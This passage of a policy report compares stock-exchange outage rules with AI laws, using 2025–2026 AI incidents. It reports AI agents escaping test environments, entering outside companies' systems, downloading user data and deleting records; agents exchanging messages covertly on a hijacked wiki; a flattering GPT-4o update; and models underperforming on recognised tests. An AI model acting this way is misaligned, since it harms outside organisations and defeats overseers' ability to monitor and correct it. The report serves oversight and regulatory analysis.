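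Users' complaints are more independent of the developers, but they are hard to interpret. Ookla, which measures internet performance, counted the days when complaints about a service exceeded ten times its median. Across four AI services, such days rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them for Claude, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*. If the median covers the whole period, a service with a growing audience will cross the threshold more easily in later months, even if its faults are no more serious.

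### Several services down at once

On Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok were all impaired for the same 93 minutes. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) worked out the overlap from the companies' incident records. OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic blamed infrastructure. Grok's developer reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", which suggests that other companies' services ran there too. No company linked the three failures.

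In September, ChatGPT was down 0.36 percent of the time and claude.ai 0.6 percent. If their faults were independent, both would be down at once for roughly 11 minutes a year at those rates. Their outages overlapped for eight times as long in one morning, even without counting Grok. The outages may have been connected, but the overlap does not prove it, because both services may fail more often during busy American working hours. Users who leave a failed service may also overload its rivals.

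Simultaneous failures weaken the argument that AI customers can switch to another developer. Switching also takes preparation. Ticong points out that software built for one developer's API will not move to another automatically unless someone has set this up in advance. Staff may also need new accounts, permissions and prompts. A company could find these obstacles by removing its main model from a workflow for a day, much as brokers test their links to an exchange's backup.

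There is little evidence on how many organisations could switch providers. After the June 2025 outage at OpenAI, the content software company Prepr listed its own AI features as disrupted for almost 20 hours, according to Pingoru's *OpenAI Service Disruption Notice* (2025), so Prepr's customers could lose a service even if they had no contract with OpenAI. By contrast, during one set of overlapping outages at Claude, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, the University of Iowa saw no direct impact on campus users and suggested other tools for critical tasks.

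The number of users is a poor measure of dependence. OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in July 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026), but most of them could presumably wait an hour for an answer. The 10 million who used its agents each week were more exposed, since an agent may stop halfway through a task and leave files or accounts partly updated. To judge dependence, a regulator would need to know which tasks stop during an outage and how long a substitute takes to start. The registers of technology contracts that EU financial firms keep could provide some of this information for that industry.

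### Worse answers from a working service

In August and early September 2025, Claude kept answering while three faults made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) attributed all three to the infrastructure that runs the models, and denied that the company ever lowers quality to cope with demand.

One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose. It began on 5 August and affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine change to how traffic was distributed made it much more common. In the worst hour, 16 percent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the affected models, went to the wrong servers. A second fault, in a server setting, put stray characters into some answers and broke some of the code Claude wrote. The third was in software that prepares the model's calculations for Google's chips. A language model writes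 by repeatedly choosing the next piece of text from the most probable candidates, and this fault sometimes removed good candidates before the choice.

Users noticed the problems that three infrastructure bugs caused in Claude before Anthropic did. Their complaints at first looked like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that Anthropic admitted the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long. Anthropic opened an incident in September, about a month after the first bug began, and posted updates in *Model output quality* (2025).

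Average test scores are a poor way to find a fault like this. Suppose a model normally answers 80 percent of test questions correctly, and a fault lowers this to 60 percent for one request in a hundred. The overall score falls from 80 to 79.8 percent. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone typically moves the score by more than a percentage point, so nobody would notice the drop. But a customer who sends 200 requests has an 87 percent chance of getting at least one affected answer. Engineers would do better to send the same requests to different groups of servers and compare the answers, because the fault would show up as a difference between groups.

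Rolling back the changes worked, but not on every platform at once. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's notice that the routing fault had affected Sonnet 4 until 4 September. Customers who used Claude through other companies' clouds waited longer. According to the timeline in FAUN.dev, Anthropic completed the routing repair on Google's platform on 16 September and on Amazon's on 18 September, 44 days after the fault began.

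Two faults in 2026 affected customers' usage and spending limits instead of the models' answers. On 6 March, OpenAI's system counted Codex use too quickly for about six and a half hours, so customers could reach their limits early, according to IsDown's *Issues with Increased Codex Usage Rate* (2026). Pingoru's *Anthropic Outage History* (2026) records a similar mistake on 7 October, when Anthropic wrongly paused some organisations for reaching their spending limits. In both cases, the models could still produce normal answers, so a monitor that only checked whether they responded would have missed the problem.

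### Harmful behaviour after an update

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The model praised poor ideas and sometimes encouraged users' anger or impulsive plans. OpenAI later said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial on their own, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

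The update passed OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery and launched anyway. It completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, the company had concluded from complaints and internal signals that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night as a quick fix, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The rollback worked, but it could not undo the advice users had already received.

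ASX's long testing programme also missed its fault in 2020, but a simple automatic check could have caught the impossible prices that resulted. Excessive praise is harder to check for because no clear boundary separates it from ordinary praise. Users may rate it highly, and a release test based on their approval will then favour the faulty version.

The harmful changes to xAI's Grok in 2025 were to the instructions and code around the model. On 14 May, someone altered the instructions for the version of Grok that answers posts on the social network X, and it began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said the change was unauthorised and had bypassed its review process. It promised to publish the instructions, tighten the review and monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

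Less than two months later, another change led Grok to post antisemitic messages and praise Hitler. xAI said that outdated code had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo extremist posts by X users. The company removed the code, apologised and said the underlying model was not the cause. Users had spotted both episodes on X, where Grok's answers are public, and would have found it much harder to see a pattern in private conversations.

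xAI had another serious failure at the start of 2026. After X made it easier to edit pictures with Grok, users had it produce sexualised images of real women and children from ordinary photographs. X limited the feature to paying subscribers, then announced restrictions on edits that put real people in revealing clothing. It did not need an earlier version of the software to do this, but restricting the feature could not retrieve images that people had already copied.

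### AI agents that left their test environments

The most serious disclosures of 2026 concerned models that developers were still testing. Before releasing a model, developers test how well it can attack computers by giving it practice targets in an environment that is supposed to be sealed off. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped such an environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026) reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI models. OpenAI acknowledged the breach only after Hugging Face announced it, according to Tech.co's *AI Models Are Breaking Free*.

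That news led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models reached real organisations. An outside testing partner, Irregular, had built the test environments. The models' instructions said the environments were not connected to the internet, but they were, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

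The earliest of these incidents happened in April, about three months before anyone noticed. Anthropic began its search on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By Friday it had identified the three cases. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on Monday, and published its report on Thursday 30 July. The two organisations it had been able to reach by then had not detected the activity themselves. If the SEC's deadlines had applied from Friday, Anthropic would have had to notify a regulator immediately and submit a written report by Saturday.

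Both companies later admitted that their incidents had gone further than they first reported, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*. While assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in records its first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other incidents as serious.

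Anthropic also changed its explanation in the follow-up. In July, it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, mainly because the models treated the outside systems as part of a simulation in their written reasoning. After editing and rerunning parts of the records, Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed strong evidence that the systems were real and had been reckless in pursuing their task. For one incident, the July report had described access to several hundred rows of a company's data. The follow-up added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

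Rollback was of little use. Anthropic could close the internet connection, but this did not undo what its models had done to other organisations. Going back to an older model would not have solved the problem either, because the January incident involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest of the four models. In a simulated repeat of one incident, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. The newer models always stated first that their environment was simulated, which was true in this test, so the results may not predict their behaviour on real systems.

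The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found more cases of models hacking during its own tests. It was adding monitoring that can stop an agent during a test, as well as limits on internet access, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). An independent tester can therefore cause the same harm as a developer.

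### Where the exchange categories stop fitting

The table applies Regulation SCI's categories (disruptions, compliance issues and intrusions) to the AI cases as if developers were exchanges.

| Failure | Closest category | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Outages of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok | Disruption | Good |
| Claude's worse answers in 2025 | Disruption | Partial, since normal quality has no agreed measure |
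| Overcounted use and wrongly paused customers | Compliance issue | Good, if published limits count as the developer's rules |
| GPT-4o's flattery | None | Poor, unless a developer's guidelines for its models count as rules |
| Grok's extremist posts and sexualised images | Compliance issue | Good only where the content broke a law or a binding rule |
| Agents that entered outside systems | Intrusion at the victim | None at the developer |

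An inspector can compare an exchange's software with the rules the exchange has filed with the SEC. In April 2025, OpenAI's published guidelines instructed its models not to flatter users, but a developer writes such guidelines itself and can change them at any time. If a regulator treated every departure from them as a violation, developers would have a reason to make them vaguer.

The drop in Claude's quality could count as a significant degradation of normal operation, and so as a disruption. An exchange's engineers can usually establish what normal operation is, because the same orders in the same sequence should produce the same trades. A language model may give different answers to the same question, and some are wrong even when everything works as intended. A developer would have to choose a set of tasks, and an acceptable drop in performance on them, before a fault occurred. Otherwise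 it could decide afterwards that the drop was too small to count.

Of these failures, the escaped agents fit the SEC's rule worst. Under the rule, an intrusion is an unauthorised entry into the institution's own systems, but in these incidents the developer's software entered someone else's. The incidents also began in test environments, which the SEC mostly left out of its rule. A poorly separated test system endangers an exchange because an intruder could get in through it. An AI agent can also get out through one and do serious harm before the model has any customers.

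Some failures also belong in more than one category. If an update made a model give illegal advice to a tenth of its users and time out for the rest, a report like those exchanges file would have to cover both a compliance issue and a disruption. The SEC's rule allows for this, but a public tally that gave each event only one label would lose information.

### A record that developers mostly write themselves

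Status pages are useful, but they don't reliably show when a failure began. On 23 July, OpenAI's service started failing at 7:44 a.m. Pacific time. The company opened a public incident 52 minutes later, according to BTW Media. Almost two hours after that, it still had not disclosed the cause, the region or the number of customers affected. On 3 September, complaints on Downdetector, a site that collects users' reports, rose before the companies' official notices appeared. On 14 August, some users could not reach Anthropic's status page for about three hours because of an invalid security certificate.

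Independent databases partly depend on the same notices and can add errors. *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (2026), an AI-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor, states that the companies confirmed outages at all four chatbots on 3 September, including Gemini. But Google had not confirmed a widespread outage when Ticong reported on the event, and Notebookcheck found no official notice of one. Pingoru's page on Anthropic averages 166 incidents over two years to get 6.8 a month, but its count began only in March 2026, so the true monthly average was several times higher.

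The monitor's threshold for inclusion is also unclear. It treated loss of access in the September failures as a direct harm to users, but its entry on a Claude outage in July, OECD's *Anthropic's Claude AI Experiences Brief Service Outage* (2026), stressed that the effects were limited to unavailability. The July outage lasted less than an hour, so the difference may be reasonable, but neither explanation gives the number of users or minutes at which an outage counts as an incident.

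Comparisons between developers are especially risky because a company that searches millions of records and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that never searches. Anthropic's first count was six runs out of 141,006 in which a model entered an outside system, or about one in 23,500. Nobody can say whether that is high or low without similar searches by other developers, and the later discovery of a fourth incident shows that the count was incomplete. Anthropic has since given METR access to records and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR can examine records from outside the period of the known incidents, so it does not have to rely on the company's own selection.

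## What AI laws and developers' own rules already require

California, New York and the European Union have each passed a law on the most capable AI models. As of December 2026, California's and the EU's are in force, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. Because all three mostly concern severe harm, they cover incident reports and risk assessments, as the exchange rules do, but barely cover capacity and backups.

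### California: a developer must keep its published promises

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The count includes later fine-tuning, so a developer can cross the threshold by training an older model further. A model trained below the threshold is not covered, even if it is just as capable. Most duties fall on "large" developers, whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

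A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft, uses outside assessors and responds to incidents. The law lets the developer decide most of the content but requires it to follow the framework. A developer that breaks its framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. Exchanges must also follow their own rules, but they file those rules with the SEC. An AI developer can change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

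The framework only has to cover catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain behaviour, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control.

When a developer releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one, it must publish a report on the model's intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and state how far outsiders were involved. Each large developer explains in its framework when a modification counts as substantial, much as each exchange sets its own criteria for a material change. The law does not address changes to the instructions or filters around a model, so changes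 like those behind Grok's extremist posts in 2025 might not need a report. Developers also do not have to notify the state before a release.

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. An event qualifies if it is one of the following:

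- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

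An outage or a drop in the quality of answers does not qualify as a reportable incident. The break-ins by AI agents at other companies during tests in 2026 probably do not qualify either, since nobody has reported injuries or damage on that scale. They would qualify only if the agents had deceived their developers in the way the law describes. Smaller developers above the computing threshold must report incidents too, but the penalty clause names only large developers.

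California's law covers models that a developer uses only internally. Large developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months unless they propose another reasonable schedule. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from public records requests, but starting in 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must give the legislature and governor an anonymised annual report on incidents. The SEC does not publish an annual count of incidents at exchanges.

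SB 53 is milder than SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the law firm ZwillGen, SB 53 omits several of the earlier bill's requirements, including annual outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and the ability to shut a model down completely.

### New York: three days' notice to a financial regulator

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amend it, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. The amendment brought the law closer to California's and changed the test for which developers count as large from one based on computing to one based on revenue, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

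New York's RAISE Act still sets a much shorter deadline for incident reports than California does. It is 72 hours, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law applies to frontier models developed, deployed or operating in New York, so a developer with customers there probably cannot avoid it by training its models elsewhere.

A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, will administer the law. The amended act gives the department broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York could therefore add more detailed duties without a new statute. Large developers will pay for the oversight through assessments, but the final law omits an earlier requirement for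 outside audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, published before the amendment passed.

Illinois has gone further on audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act provides for a yearly third-party audit, according to Zhang Ying (2026) in *Internet Law Review*.

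Federal law could displace these state duties. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, and the Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equally strict federal reporting standard instead of its own. New York's new office will have a similar power, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order alone cannot repeal a state law.

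### The EU: a general duty and a voluntary code

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay" (Article 55, quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

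The Act's definition of a serious incident is broader than California's. According to DLA Piper (2025), it includes a single death, serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An AI outage would qualify only if it led to one of these. Grok's sexualised images of real people might qualify even without an injury if they breached EU laws on fundamental rights.

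A code of practice that the Commission published in 2025 fills in the details. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act, or demonstrate compliance in another way. OpenAI has signed all of it. The code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death.

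The code also comes closer than the state laws to controlling changes to models. When signatories release a model, they give the AI Office a report that includes a risk assessment. If a planned change would seriously undermine that assessment, they must redo the assessment before releasing the change. They must also have qualified outsiders evaluate the model, unless it is about as safe as one they have already assessed or they have searched for an evaluator without success. An exchange, by contrast, must test every software change but can use its own staff for its yearly review.

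The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

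An early report to the AI Office exposed a gap in the code's deadlines. OpenAI's agents took over a disused German-language wiki and used it for two months to exchange messages, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers, rather than OpenAI or the AI Office, discovered this. OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September 2026, and its leaders had known for weeks. The company later filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when. The Next Web pointed out that nobody has shown any theft or measurable harm, so it is unclear which deadline applied, if any. Regulation SCI, by contrast, can require a report of a fault before anyone knows whether it did harm.

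### The deadlines applied to one incident

On Friday 24 July 2026, Anthropic identified three cases of Claude models reaching real organisations. The table shows when a first report would have been due under each rule if the rule had applied and its reporting period had started that day.

| Rule | First report due |
|---|---|
| Regulation SCI | Immediately, then in writing by Saturday 25 July |
| New York's RAISE Act | Monday 27 July |
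| EU code of practice, for a cybersecurity breach | Wednesday 29 July |
| California's SB 53 | Saturday 8 August |

Anthropic published its account on 30 July, which would have met California's reporting deadline but not New York's or the EU's. However, New York's law was not yet in force, the incidents probably did not meet California's definition of a reportable incident, and whether the EU's rules applied is disputed.

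### Does the EU law reach research testing?

OpenAI said that a research model it had never released played the main role in the Hugging Face breach. That is a problem for the Commission because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they reach the market. The Act also exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Zhang argues that the law was written for finished models and leaves a gap for those still in development.

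The opposing argument depends on what counts as placing a model on the market. The Act applies to a company that supplies an AI system "for own use in the Union". According to one of its recitals (the explanatory passages before the articles), a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into such a system and puts that system into service. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that a developer could therefore bring a model under the law just by giving its own staff an agent built on it. Pistillo works at Apollo Research, which has since become one of OpenAI's outside assessors.

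On this view, the exemption for scientific research is narrow, because it applies only if research is the sole purpose, and another recital treats research aimed at a product separately. Pistillo compares this with EU chemicals law, which exempts small experiments under controlled conditions but treats work on scaling up production as product research. Using a model to build a company's next commercial model seems closer to product research than to a small experiment. The comparison is not decisive, however, because the EU's data protection law interprets scientific research broadly and includes technological development and privately funded work. The recital on internal systems also has an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

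Even Pistillo's reading arguably leaves out tests done before a company starts using a model internally, so it may not cover the models that escaped if they were only being tested. If the developers were already using them internally, the Commission may still have to show that this use took place in the EU, since both developers are based in California.

The code more easily covers a model that later goes on sale, because it requires signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. One of Anthropic's incidents involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which the company later released, so this argument fits that incident better than it fits OpenAI's unreleased research model.

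Legal writers disagree about what the law covers. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house exempts it. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach, as it did, but that the duty may not cover similar incidents in future.

*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office's requests to leading developers asked about outside evaluation, how developers monitor the use of their models, and security, including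 whether models could break out of their test environments.

On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission replied that it had only sent requests and was still assessing the answers (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. That theory would let the Commission focus on how the companies prepared their tests, much as the SEC looks at an exchange's policies rather than the outage.

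### What developers have promised

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, the work of making later models more powerful. Anthropic calls the wait an experiment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

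The wait resembles a staged release, with the developer's own researchers as one stage. No AI law requires it. The exchange rules don't either, perhaps because an exchange's software does not help design its successor. If Anthropic wrote the wait into its published framework, SB 53 would require the company to follow it. A promise made only in an essay is weaker, although California also forbids materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

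Anthropic and OpenAI now both let outsiders work inside their companies. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. The following month, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

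In some ways, these arrangements go further than Regulation SCI, which allows an exchange's own employees to conduct the yearly review and keeps the results from the public. But SEC inspectors can enter an exchange without its permission and refer their findings to enforcement staff, while METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it. The comparison with bank examiners also leaves out the powers examiners have to make banks comply.

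### AI suppliers to banks and exchanges

Financial regulators mostly influence AI developers through the firms that buy from them. If a US exchange used a developer's model in its surveillance software, Regulation SCI would make the exchange responsible for that system. The exchange would have to test each change, including a new version of the model, before it went live, so it would need the developer either to keep the old version available or to give notice before replacing it.

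In the EU, a bank may have to report an AI outage that the developer does not have to report. OpenAI's outage of 23 July 2026 lasted almost seven hours, over the two-hour threshold in the standards under DORA, the EU's law on financial firms' technology. If a bank ran a critical customer service on OpenAI's models and the outage affected more than a tenth of that service's clients, the bank would normally have to classify the incident as major and report it within four hours of doing so. OpenAI would not have to report the outage to the AI Office unless it caused one of the harms in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident.

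The EU and UK regimes for critical suppliers could also apply directly to AI developers, though the EU's first list included no company whose main business was AI. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the UK government to use its powers on important AI and cloud suppliers, and called for stress tests of how financial firms would cope with an AI-related shock.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, warned in 2024 that banks' reliance on a few AI suppliers could threaten financial stability. Its recommendations are not binding, so any that follow its 2026 consultation on AI will affect suppliers only if national authorities act on them.

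### Exchange duties and the nearest AI duties

The AI duties in this table come from SB 53, the RAISE Act, and the EU's AI Act and code of practice, unless the table names another source.

| Exchange duty | Nearest AI duty | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate future load and run capacity stress tests | None | Developers need not show that a service can handle peak demand |
| Test every software change before release | Assess the risks of new models and of large modifications | Small changes, and changes to the software around a model, may escape |
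| Report material changes to the regulator every quarter | Publish a report at release (California); report on each model to the AI Office (EU code) | No regular list of completed and planned changes |
| Report failures immediately, then in writing within 24 hours | Report within 15 days (California), 72 hours (New York, from 2027) or two to 15 days (EU code) | The duties cover severe harm or danger, not ordinary outages or worse answers |
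| Tell members about failures | None for ordinary failures | Customers depend on voluntary status pages |
| Follow the institution's own rules | Follow the published framework (California) | The framework covers only catastrophic risk, and the developer can rewrite it |
| Keep a distant backup, with recovery goals and yearly tests | None | No recovery time, second site or practice switch |
| Review compliance every year | Review the framework every year (California); outside evaluation of models (EU code); assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI (voluntary) | California and New York require no outside audit, and the assessors depend on the companies' consent |
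| Answer for systems that contractors run | Oversight of designated suppliers to financial firms (DORA and UK rules) | No general duty to manage the companies that host or test a developer's models |

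## Which elements carry over to AI

Some of the exchange duties would need little more than new definitions to work in an AI law. Others depend on assumptions that do not hold for AI, such as the idea that a service should resume as soon as possible after a failure, so simply copying the duties would not close these gaps.

### Notice before the facts are settled

An exchange writes its 24-hour notice to the SEC on a "good faith, best efforts basis", according to eCFR, and corrects it later. The same approach would suit AI developers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's first accounts of their agents' break-ins in 2026 both proved incomplete, and requiring a complete account would have delayed any notice by weeks. Early notice can also help other developers. Anthropic searched its records only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident. A regulator could have warned other developers before OpenAI went public.

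The hard part is defining an AI event. If a chatbot answers a billion requests a day and one answer in a million is seriously harmful, it gives 1,000 such answers daily, and nobody would read a separate notice about each. For financial markets, Gupta, Papyshev and Kwok (2025), in *Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble*, propose a numerical definition. An incident is significant if AI-driven trades move a price by more than 5 percent, or make trading volume differ by more than 20 percent from its 30-day average. Harmful advice has no equivalent of a market price, so a definition for chatbots and agents would have to concentrate on faults in the system. A developer might have to report when:

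- an important service fails or slows down for longer than a set time
- the quality of answers falls outside limits that the developer set beforehand
- safety filters or monitoring stop working
- a model acts outside the environment or permissions its operator gave it, even during a test.

Developers would not have to report constantly if they could put minor incidents in a quarterly summary like the SEC's. One tracker counted 35 incidents at OpenAI in July 2026, most of them minor, while the SEC expects about five non-trivial failures a year from each exchange. Inspectors would have to check a sample of the summaries, because a serious fault can end up in one if a firm understates it, as OCC did with its clearing fund error.

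The SEC excluded test systems from its rule so that institutions would not test less thoroughly to avoid filing reports. The last item on the list is based on the same reasoning. A developer would have to report a model that got out of a sealed test environment, but not one that behaved badly inside it, because the test is meant to find such behaviour.

### Changes to instructions, filters and tools

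A rule that applied only to new models would miss the kinds of changes that caused OpenAI's 2026 outages and Grok's extremist posts. It would also have to define "new model". *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that this is hard because developers constantly fine-tune, combine and build on existing models. Regulation SCI avoids the problem by requiring a test before any change to a live system and a report only on material changes. An AI version would cover the model's weights, its instructions and filters, the tools an agent can use and the software that routes requests.

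No list of tests can cover everything a model might do. Suppose an update makes a chatbot give dangerous medical advice in one conversation out of 10,000. A test of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including even one case. The developer would need about 30,000 conversations to raise the chance to 95 percent, and would still have to recognise the bad advice. If 500 million people each have one conversation a week, the chatbot will give dangerous advice about 50,000 times in the first week after the update.

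Unlike exchange software, frontier models may also deliberately underperform on tests they recognise. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites evidence that they can.

A staged release partly addresses both problems. If the developer first gives the update to 1 percent of users for a day, it will see about 700,000 real conversations, of which about 70 will contain the dangerous advice. It may find them through automated checks or complaints before the other 99 percent get the update. An AI rule could copy the requirement in the EU's DORA standards for a plan to undo a faulty change, but it would have to add its own requirement for staged releases.

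Strict testing could delay urgent fixes, so the rule could let developers restore an earlier, tested version immediately and require new tests only for new material.

### Enough capacity for the safety checks

Exchanges test their capacity to keep trading going. An AI developer that runs short of capacity can slow its answers or limit its heaviest users, and most people can wait. For ordinary use, developers and their business customers could probably deal with capacity in their contracts.

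The filters that block dangerous requests and the software that monitors AI agents need capacity too. Suppose a monitor can check 10,000 agent actions a second, and the load rises to 12,000 a second for half an hour. By the end, 3.6 million actions are waiting to be checked, and a harmful one could go unnoticed for six minutes, long enough for an agent to delete a lot of files. The developer could instead hold every action until the monitor had checked it, but users would then have to wait. A stress test should show which of these happens, and managers should choose between them before the load arrives.

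Regulation SCI gives some basis for stress-testing the monitors that oversee AI agents. Its definition of covered systems includes market surveillance, so exchanges have to stress-test the software that looks for manipulation as well as the software that matches orders. Surveillance can catch up after trading resumes because investigators can study the records later, but a monitor meant to stop an AI agent has to keep up with the agent as it acts.

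The case for this duty depends more on reasoning than on experience, since the best-documented AI failures of 2025 and 2026 did not involve overloaded filters. Developers may provide better data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing figures on how well the company can oversee its AI agents and intervene in what they do. Such figures would be more useful if they showed performance at peak load as well as on average.

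### Backups, and when to stop instead

An exchange's backup runs the same software in another place. A second copy of an AI model would help after a fire or power cut, but if the model itself has started to misbehave, the copy will do the same.

An older model is the quickest substitute for one that fails, provided the developer keeps it installed. Customers would need to check that their own instructions and tools still worked with it. A model from another developer protects against more kinds of failure, although the overlapping outages of September 2026 show that both developers' models may be down at the same time. Employees are the least likely to fail for the same reason as the AI, but they are slow. Suppose a bank's AI handles 6,000 customer enquiries an hour and an employee can handle 12. Replacing the AI would take 500 employees. If only 5 percent of the enquiries are urgent, 25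 employees could handle those while the rest waited.

A bank knows which enquiries are urgent and an AI developer doesn't, so it makes sense for customers to plan the backups for essential services, as UK financial firms already do. The developer would have to keep old versions of its model available for a fixed period and warn customers before withdrawing them.

Stopping a dangerous model may be safer than continuing to run it. A two-hour recovery target could push staff to restart the model before they understood what had gone wrong. An AI rule should instead limit how long a developer may take to stop a model, and set no deadline for restarting one stopped for safety reasons. Mehta borrows the "living will", a bank's plan for its own orderly closure, and suggests that developers plan how to interrupt or retire a dangerous model. Writing the plan would also reveal who depends on the model.

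Stopping a widely used model could also do harm, for example in a hospital that relied on it, which is a good reason to rehearse a shutdown by removing the model from one service at a time. The stop control must also work independently of the system it stops, unlike the Tokyo exchange's controls in 2020.

### A yearly review without settled standards

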